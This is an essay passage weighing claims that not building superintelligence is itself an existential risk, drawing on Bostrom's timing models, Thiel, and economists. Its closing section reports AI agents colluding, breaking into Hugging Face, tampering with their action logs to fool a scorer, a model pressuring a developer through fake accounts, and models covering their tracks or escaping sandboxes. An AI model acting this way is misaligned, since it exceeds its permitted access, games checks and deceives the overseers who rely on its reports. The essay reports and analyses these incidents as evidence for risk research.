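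If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median estimate for the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI is 2%, and the median expert attributes about 30% of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of about 7%, which again leaves about 5% for everything else. So these experts don't seem to expect rapid progress in AI to reduce the other dangers much. Subtracting medians is crude, and the experts may have given little thought to AI's protective uses, which the institute planned to cover in its next survey. But Kaplan's argument needs the other dangers to differ greatly between the two futures, and there is no sign of that in these estimates.

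### Stagnation

Humanity could also lose its prospects without a disaster, if science and the economy stopped advancing. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir and has invested in many AI companies, thinks fear of catastrophe makes this more likely. In remarks quoted in the magazine Arc, he says existential risk "pushes us towards stagnation and distracts us from it".

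Not building advanced AI could lead to catastrophe if scientific problems get harder while fewer people are available to work on them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the world's population will probably peak and begin to fall this century. If machines can't take over the research, discovery might slow almost to a halt, and people would then remain on one planet until something killed them.

Some people who care most about the far future argue that if a civilisation could have settled other stars but never leaves the Earth, it achieves so little of its potential that the outcome is nearly as bad as extinction. This follows only if we compare every future with the best one imaginable. Most people wouldn't call it a catastrophe if billions of people lived good lives for hundreds of thousands of years.

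A long future may not require advanced AI. Mandel points out that the Sun will become a red giant in 5 to 6 billion years and destroy the Earth, so our descendants will need technology that nobody has yet. That leaves billions of years to invent it, with or without AI. He also cites the physicist J. Richard Gott, who used a statistical argument based on our species' age to estimate that it will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total. Even that estimate leaves room for delaying AI by decades or centuries.

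Man-made dangers leave less time. If a stagnant civilisation faced a 1% risk of extinction every century, it would have an even chance of dying out within about 7,000 years. If AI would lower that risk and nothing else would, this is a serious argument against forgoing AI for ever. At the same rate, a 50-year delay would carry a risk of about 0.5%, or an expected loss of 40 million lives at today's population. On these grounds, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the extinction risk from AI by more than half a percentage point.

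Bostrom told New Humanist that superintelligence is "the big unlock", and that any path to a really great future must pass through it "sooner or later". Even if he is right, building it later would be enough. Weaker AI may also keep science moving in the meantime. Ord mentions AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Biologists had worked out about 50,000 structures when he wrote his book, and AlphaFold has since predicted 200 million. Nobody knows whether tools like this could prevent stagnation for thousands of years, but they make it unlikely that science would stall during a pause of a decade or two.

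### A less careful rival builds it first

Some people think AI is dangerous and want to build it anyway, because they expect somebody worse to build it if they don't. The New Humanist essayist sees this attitude among the heads of AI companies, who seem to trust their own superintelligence to save humanity and expect their rivals' to destroy it. In 2016 Elon Musk accused Google DeepMind of wanting "one mind to rule the world". He now says people can trust his own company, xAI, to develop superintelligence.

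The same argument applies to countries. In *Political Theology* (2024), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, Thiel described an intuition that people who want to stop language models are doing what the Chinese Communist Party wants. But he also worried that if AI helps the United States more than China, China might decide that it can't wait and invade Taiwan early.

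This scenario does better on the three questions than most of the others. A country without superintelligence might have no defence against one that has it. If a rival is close behind, a delay of months could lose the lead. The result could be extinction, or a permanent dictatorship under whoever controls the system.

However, this catastrophe would happen because someone builds advanced AI, not because nobody does. The argument assumes that a carelessly built superintelligence could destroy or enslave humanity, so a critic who uses it has accepted the warning about AI, or at least the part about misuse, and can't also dismiss that warning as speculation. The argument is a good reason for one company or country not to stop alone. It is a much weaker objection to a treaty that binds everyone, which is what Miotti, Yudkowsky and Soares want.

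Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's superintelligence has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a careless rival's has a 20% chance. If the careful developer stops and the rival is certain to succeed, the risk rises from 5% to 20%. If the careful developer stops under a treaty that reduces the rival's chance of success to 10%, the risk falls to 2%. If the careful developer finishes first and the rival builds its own system afterwards, the total risk is 24%, which is worse than if the careful developer had stopped. To avoid that, the careful developer would have to defend humanity against the second system or prevent anyone from building it.

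The argument can also lead to the carelessness it is meant to prevent, because if every developer believes its rivals are worse, each has a reason not to slow down. Ord describes how competition between a few laboratories grew into a race between the world's largest companies, and says racing leads developers to cut corners on safety.

### Tyranny in the name of safety

A ban on superintelligence works only if nobody cheats, so someone has to monitor the people who own powerful computers. Thiel fears such monitoring could lead to a permanent world dictatorship. He told Cowen that any list of existential risks should include a totalitarian world government, which he finds "at least as scary as the others". He was thinking partly of a 2019 essay in which, he said, Bostrom considered effective global government, effective policing and worldwide control of computing power as ways to stop AI risks.

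Thiel presents the danger in religious terms. He expects the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, to gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He gave further lectures in Rome in March 2026 and published an essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", in July, as Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* (2026) recounts. Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) explains that Thiel thinks these campaigners are unwittingly building the institutions a future tyrant would need when they call for worldwide treaties, shared regulations and AI moratoriums.

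Cowen objected that the world seems more likely to break up into chaos than to unite under one ruler. Thiel replied that he would have said the same after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but what followed was relatively little terrorism, the Patriot Act and close monitoring of people and their money. This is good evidence that fear can produce surveillance that outlasts the emergency, but weak evidence that it leads to a permanent world dictatorship, which is what an existential catastrophe would require. Thiel also mentions *One World or None*, a film that atomic scientists made after 1945 to argue that only a world government could prevent nuclear destruction. So far there has been no world government and no nuclear destruction, and governments have limited nuclear weapons and banned biological ones by treaty, however imperfectly.

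An essayist in New Humanist's Winter 2025 edition takes up a milder version of Thiel's warning, in which frightened democracies may pass emergency laws that remain after the panic fades. The essayist's main example is a 2024 report that proposed an international system to monitor the computing power used to train advanced AI. Thiel called the report a blueprint for totalitarianism that could let governments monitor every keystroke on every computer. The essayist thinks this sounds exaggerated but notes the report's own warning that such a system could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

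The essayist still supports regulating AI, through laws that people can debate in public, challenge in court and reverse, and worries just as much that industry lobbying will make the rules too weak. The European Union's AI Act meets that standard fairly well because elected bodies voted for it, but it has no expiry date that would force lawmakers to reconsider it. Tyranny is therefore a risk of enforcing a ban badly, and better drafting can reduce that risk.

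The length of the ban matters too. In a paper the essayist quotes, Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues want the closest scrutiny for the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. Inspectors can visit the buildings that house these machines without reading anybody's keystrokes. But computing gets cheaper, and eventually much smaller machines might be able to train a dangerous system. A ban lasting many decades would then need far more intrusive monitoring than a pause of a few years. Thiel's warning is therefore a much stronger objection to forgoing superintelligence than to delaying it, although governments might keep the powers they take for a short pause after it ends.

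Building AI could lead to tyranny as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts estimated a roughly 25% chance that at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. Without that assumption, they expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. Some argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. The columnist Ross Douthat similarly suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's surveillance technology.

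Lichtenberg notes that Thiel's description of the Antichrist closely matches the people who want to regulate his investments. That is a reason to check Thiel's claims carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. Lichtenberg also raises a better objection, which is that Thiel's framing ends the discussion. If everyone who wants to regulate AI serves the Antichrist, nobody can ask whether a particular regulation is good.

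### Certain deaths and conjectural extinctions

The most certain cost of not building advanced AI is that people will go on dying of diseases it might have cured. These are the deaths Bostrom has in mind when he writes that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence, and they are not an existential catastrophe. The other scenarios could be existential, but none of them is certain:

| Scenario | Would it happen without advanced AI? | Would only superintelligence prevent it? | Would a delay of some years matter? | Is it existential? |
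|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from disease and ageing | Certainly | Not for many diseases; unknown for ageing | Yes | No |
| Asteroid or supervolcano | Very unlikely this century | Probably not | Hardly | Possibly |
| Engineered pandemic | Conjectural | Probably not | Yes | Possibly |
| Nuclear war | Conjectural | Unclear that it would help | Yes | Probably not by itself |
| Stagnation | Conjectural | Unknown | Hardly | Only if permanent |
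| Careless rival | No, because the rival builds it | Possibly | Yes, if the rival is close | Possibly |
| Tyranny from enforcing a ban | Conjectural | No, better laws might | Less than a permanent ban | Only if worldwide and permanent |

No scenario in the table is both certain and existential. The symmetry objection looks strongest when critics treat ordinary deaths and extinction as one risk. The claim "Without AI we will all die" combines the certainty of ordinary deaths with the scale of extinction, so it seems to outweigh an openly uncertain warning about AI.

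We can reasonably add the two kinds of loss if we weight each by its own probability. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 and the deaths that AI might prevent count as a loss of 5. Those deaths are certain without AI, but AI's ability to prevent them isn't, so suppose it has a 50% chance of doing so. Suppose also that there is a 0.5% chance of an extinction that only AI would have prevented. The expected loss from not building AI is then 2.5 for the deaths plus 0.5 for extinction, or 3 in total. Someone who combined the size of extinction with the certainty of the deaths would get 100 instead.

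People who warn about AI can make the same mistake, for example by citing frauds that already happen as evidence that extinction is likely.

On a person-affecting view, only people who exist or will exist anyway count. Someone who holds this view may consider ordinary deaths almost as bad as extinction, since everyone now alive eventually dies either way. That is a coherent reason to want AI soon, but it depends on how much AI would lengthen those people's lives. The risks of asteroids, stagnation and the death of the Sun add almost nothing to this argument.

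## How much AI risk would the benefits justify?

On a person-affecting view, we are choosing between dying one by one, as people always have, and risking all dying at once for a chance of much longer lives. Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is the most developed attempt to calculate the losses on each side and work out how large a risk would be worth taking. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves later generations for another paper.

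Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a heart patient deciding whether to have risky surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up over time. With surgery, the patient might die on the table today, or recover and live for many years. He thinks humanity is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day. He rejects some writers' comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe, unlike a patient who refuses surgery.

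### The simple model

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People live to about 73 on average, and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy person in their early twenties. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

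If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years if they launch and 40 if they don't. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula also allows for quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch and *m*₁ the chance after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Someone whose yearly chance of death never changes can expect 1/*m* more years, so launching is worthwhile if

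*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

This gives the following limits on the risk:

| Years expected after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, people gain only 20 years, perhaps because superintelligence cures many diseases but doesn't stop ageing. The limit for an equally good life is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

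When a reader called the 1,400 years arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. But the limit stays high even if one doubts the number a great deal. Suppose a superintelligence that spares us has only a 10% chance of stopping ageing, and otherwise leaves us with our 40 years. We could then expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the limit would be 77%. Even with a 1% chance of stopping ageing, it would be 25%. A very large reward is again making up for very weak evidence, though this isn't Pascal's wager, because his reward was infinite.

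The same calculation applies to a reader's worry that only the rich would get the treatment. If superintelligence gave 1% of people 1,400 years and the rest nothing, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 25%, but 99% of people would have taken that risk for no benefit.

### What a year of waiting costs

Since most actual proposals are for a delay, the more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later.

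Suppose the risk is 20% today. Launching now gives people 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years on average. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a 2.5% chance of death each year, so if we wait a year, 97.5% of us will still be alive for the launch. If safety work has cut the risk to 17% by then, we can expect 0.975 × 0.83 × 1,400 = 1,133 years, plus about one year for the wait itself, which is more than we would get by launching now. If the risk has fallen only to 19%, the total is about 1,107 years, and launching at once would have been better. Waiting a year is better only if it cuts the risk below about 18%.

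The 2.5% is too high for a short delay, though. It assumes that the chance of death is the same at every age, but most people die old, so fewer die in the next year than it implies. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate the break-even point is 19.4%, so waiting a year to cut the risk from 20% to 19% is worthwhile after all. The same correction would lengthen most of the shorter delays that Bostrom calculates.

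People also differ in how much they lose by waiting. Someone in their early twenties already has the low chance of death that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so by this measure they lose nothing by waiting a year, and gain from any improvement in safety. Someone who has a 10% chance of dying within the year should wait only if the risk from AI falls from 20% to about 11% or less. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason than others to want an early launch. He thinks that giving extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off would further favour speed. He rejects the view that a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life and gains little from more years, which would favour much longer delays. One of his reasons is that old people themselves usually disagree. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds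 would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

### How long to wait

To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. If *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, the best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if this is negative. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, someone who starts at 20% should wait about eight months, and someone who starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years. At 1% or 5% they should launch at once. That is easy to see for the 1% case: waiting a year can't remove more than one percentage point of risk, and in the model it costs 2.5% of people their lives.

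Under the formula, the risk at which people should stop waiting depends on how fast safety improves, not on the starting risk. With progress of 10% a year, they should launch once the risk is down to about 19%, whether it began at 50% or 99%. With progress of 50% a year, they should wait until it is down to about 3.4%. The risk would eventually reach the stopping point, so people who repeated the calculation every year would at some point find that they should launch. One reader had feared that they would always find they should wait a few years longer.

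Delays are short when progress is very fast, since the work is soon done, and usually also when it is very slow, since waiting achieves little. The longest ones combine a very high risk with slow progress. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is about 31 years. (Bostrom's table has 14.3, which a reader who recoded the model found to be a misprint.)

Bostrom then considers that many people care less about benefits the further off they are. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for only about a twentieth as much as one today, so most of the 1,400 years lose their value while the years we might lose soon keep theirs. But people have more reason to hurry if life after the launch would be twice as good. He also allows for caution about risk. Few people would toss a coin that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them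 on tails, which suggests that extra years matter less to them the more they already have.

In this table each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The delays come from Bostrom's tables, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas:

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never | Delay if risk is 20% and falls 10% a year | Delay if risk is 50% and falls 10% a year | Delay if risk is 50% and falls 1% a year |
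|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life afterwards twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Caution about long lives | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

So the 97% figure no longer holds once we apply even an ordinary discount rate. The delays also depend heavily on what we assume. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% and falling by 1% a year could use this table to defend either launching today or waiting 29 years.

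The risk at launch changes less. With all the assumptions in the last row, people would launch at a risk of 17.9% if the risk started at 20%, and at 20.6% if it started at 50%. Even in the cautious version of the model, people therefore accept roughly a one in five chance of killing everyone, unless safety work lowers the risk faster than 10% a year.

### Why the pause should come late

Safety work will probably progress faster at some stages than at others. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once developers have built it but not yet deployed it, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects rapid progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns once researchers have solved the easier problems.

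In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the capability arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. By then the risk has dropped to about 10.5%, and at the model's death rate about 3% of people have died waiting. Another year would remove only half a percentage point more. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. In all three cases, the best pause ends when the risk starts falling more slowly.

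If people could also choose how fast to develop the capability, they should often hurry. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise take five years to arrive, with safety improving by 5% a year until then. If the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to get the capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, because studying the real system for a year improves safety more than a year of preparation does. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk is 80%, the best plan is to take the full five years and then wait another 2.2 years.

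In Bostrom's most complicated model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The risk might have started at any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a test each time they have cut it by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so researchers can identify a very dangerous system but can't easily distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. In every scenario, people do better if they use the test results to decide when to launch than if they fix a date in advance, but never by more than 4%. Bostrom attributes this partly to how few and how weak the tests are. He adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

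One reader likened the strategy to driving at a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The late pause works only if developers can keep a finished superintelligence under control while they study it. If it could deceive them or escape, it would be dangerous even before deployment, and the pause would come too late. Bostrom thinks the company now in the lead is only a few months ahead, so it also couldn't pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead unless its rivals paused too.

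### What the critics say

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström ranks Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, but he writes that the prospect of policymakers getting hold of this paper gives him nightmares. He thinks that restricting the paper to people now alive gives Bostrom an excuse, because if anyone calls the advice reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

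Bostrom said something similar on the forum LessWrong, where he posted the paper. Jan Kulveit had objected that ordinary people want more than a long and pleasant life. They also want their children to do well and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may still be one part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to study the parts separately when ethics is complicated. That is a normal way to do philosophy, and the paper does state that it supports no particular policy. But it also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, and Oliver Habryka, another critic on the forum, pointed out that it makes this claim unconditionally.

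Habryka's main objection is that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in gambling humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. For example, if a medieval alchemist had a 1% chance of finding an elixir that gave everyone 1,400 years of life, the simple formula would have justified a 25% risk of exterminating humanity, a gamble most of us are glad nobody had the chance to take.

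Bostrom replied that governments care less about future generations than Habryka supposes, since they spend far more on services for people alive today than on nuclear waste or the climate, and leave their debts to later taxpayers. Another reader supported him with a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. This is decent evidence that most people don't put the far future first, but weak evidence that they would accept a 20% risk of extinction in order to live longer.

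Häggström expects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Kulveit similarly objected that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, a social planner decides on the operation instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that analysing a choice can help inform it, whoever ought to make it. This is true, but people who don't want superintelligence can't opt out of the risk the way a patient can refuse an operation.

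Other readers objected to the 97% figure. In a footnote, Bostrom says that we can treat the risk as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The formula therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certainty that 97% of people die so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. One reader argued that nearly everyone would find the second option horrifying, and that the first is even worse if we care at all about what comes after us, because it probably leaves no survivors to rebuild.

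Bostrom answered that he never meant a 97% risk to be acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and it ignores how the gains and losses are distributed and whether extra years of life are worth less. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. The first reply is fair, and his later models do lower the limit, but it doesn't answer the reader's further point that those models still recommend launching at substantial risks.

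The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. One reader, cousin_it, thinks it more likely that powerful people will align the AI to themselves and rule over everyone else forever. If a failed launch gave us 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for ones are good, each failure would cancel out a success, and the highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 97% to 49%.

Another critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely we are to extend life without superintelligence, although he admits that this could change the answer a lot. He does calculate the effect. In the scenario above, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. It grows to 6.3 years if medicine developed without superintelligence has already cut death rates to the level he hopes superintelligence would achieve, and to 14.9 years if the discount rate is also 1.5% instead of 3%. On the forum,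 he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it has been slow so far. Weaker AI might speed it up, which he regards as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

### If future generations count

Bostrom is better known for arguing almost the opposite. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he took the impersonal view, on which the lives of possible future people matter too. He now summarises the paper as showing that even very long delays in technological development can be best if they lower existential risk.

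A delay would lose only a small part of a long future, while extinction would lose all of it. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of that time, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

In practice, a delay also leaves us exposed to other catastrophes, which Ord's estimates put at about 0.07% a year. If the risk from AI is 20% today, the impersonal view favors waiting a year as long as safety work brings that risk below about 19.94%. On Bostrom's person-affecting model, it had to fall to 18%. The two views can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a delay even when they agree on every fact about AI. The impersonal view still supports building AI once safety improves more slowly than the other dangers accumulate. It also adds a reason to worry about a pause becoming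 permanent, because later generations could lose far more than we would.

The impersonal view has its own strange results. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Häggström recalls feeling "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this literally, and he now feels the same about the 2026 paper. Both results come from adding up value over enormous stretches of life and leaving out nearly everything else people care about.

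Most people's values probably lie somewhere in between, and modest concern for the future is enough to change the answer. A reader of Bostrom's paper recoded the first timing model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. The longer delay cut people's remaining life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every delay in that table would be at least 28 years.

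### What economists find

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI mostly in years of life, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones started with money. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when we should continue rapid AI progress and when we should stop it, given that it could speed up economic growth but could also kill everyone. In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction.

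Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, that it has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Another year of AI is then worth the risk, because the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six years' consumption) and the gain is 10%. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to further consumption. They should stop using AI when they value a year of life at ten times what they consume in it, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

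How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (economists call this log utility), they should run it for 40 years. They would end up about 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. As Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work, people should tolerate much more risk if AI also makes them live longer. People who are already rich gain less from more wealth, but they still value staying alive.

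In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would often prefer not to build AI that outperforms humans in all economically valuable work if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero. The result reverses only if there is no upper limit to how good life can be at a given moment, so that enough abundance could outweigh the loss of everything after extinction. They leave out accidents and misuse, and including these would make the planner even more cautious.

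Economists have also studied pausing AI development. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) contained a coding error that affected its results on when to pause. The corrected results from August 2025 show that a temporary pause is best under some assumptions.

Jones has since turned to how much to spend on making AI safer, a question that is easier to act on. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its economic output during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If that risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.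 In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. Counting them raises the figure a great deal. Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, cites 29.5% of GDP for people who also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

Effective safety spending would also shorten the wait. In Bostrom's first timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, developers should wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19%. If more money and better research raised that rate to 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years and launch at a risk of 3.4%. People who want superintelligence soon and people who mainly fear extinction would both prefer the faster progress.

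## Does the objection hold against loss of control of AI?

Bostrom and Jones treat the risk from AI as a number to put into a formula. Whether that number is more than a guess depends on how a catastrophe would happen, and the most widely discussed threat is loss of control over a misaligned system. Swoboda and colleagues compare the problem to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. It's hard to tell a machine exactly what we want, so it may end up with a goal that differs from ours. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running, has plenty of resources, and keeps the same goal. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction.

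At least five things have to happen before this becomes an existential catastrophe, and researchers have already seen some of them in a mild form:

| Link in the chain | Status | What nobody has seen |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems become capable enough to overpower people | Partly observed | A system that can keep itself going without human help |
| They pursue goals that nobody intended | Observed | An unintended goal that outlasts the task |
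| They have reasons to resist correction and act on them | Partly observed | Sustained resistance to the people in charge |
| They escape oversight | Partly observed | An escape that people could not end |
| They do irreversible harm to humanity | Conjectural | Any case at all |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, for example by running commands on a computer. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. By mistake, some of the exercises were impossible.

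The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without solving it. They could have handed in the flags then, but they had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days on this problem, though OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

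About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% managed to make a record show a different command from the one they had run. The cases of tampering METR found were small tests that were easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones.

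This is strong evidence that AI systems can work together for days toward goals nobody gave them. It is weaker evidence that they resist human control, because the agents were trying to fool a scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A typical worst case was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

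The agents also escaped oversight for a while. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking anyone. However, Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, two days after the attack escalated, and many had already stopped because their runs had ended.

The incident may not be typical of the AI that people use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which it says are often unreliable. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how training produced this behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, both of which matter a great deal for existential risk.

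### Task goals and hidden goals

Other companies' models break rules too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, though the institute doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone. More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and the institute attributes the differences in cheating mainly to how developers had trained the models. This suggests that developers can make models more capable without making them cheat more.

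In another UK AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left the model's internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

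These models were breaking rules to finish a task. A model that does this is dangerous while the task lasts, but the classic threat model requires a system that keeps working towards its own ends and waits for an opportunity. There is little sign of that so far. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how early versions of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, occasionally covered their tracks. In one test, the model found the answer in a database it wasn't supposed to read, then reported a slightly vaguer answer to avoid suspicion. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that such conduct served the assigned task and not an unrelated hidden goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone noticing. The argument rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly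 on tests, and Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise those tests more often than it believes.

A system may not need a hidden goal to resist being switched off, though. If people give it a large enough task with no clear end, it has the same reason to stay on as a system with a secret plan. This makes the third link more plausible than the lack of hidden goals suggests, but nobody has yet seen a system resist its developers for long while working on such a task.

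### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests?

Newer models break out of sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments, much less often. In November 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026). Anthropic rates the risk from the new model's misalignment as low. Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, though he disputes other parts of the company's assessment. If these numbers reflect how the model behaves in general, developers cut the problem by more than 90% within months, which is good evidence against the idea that more capable systems inevitably get harder to control.

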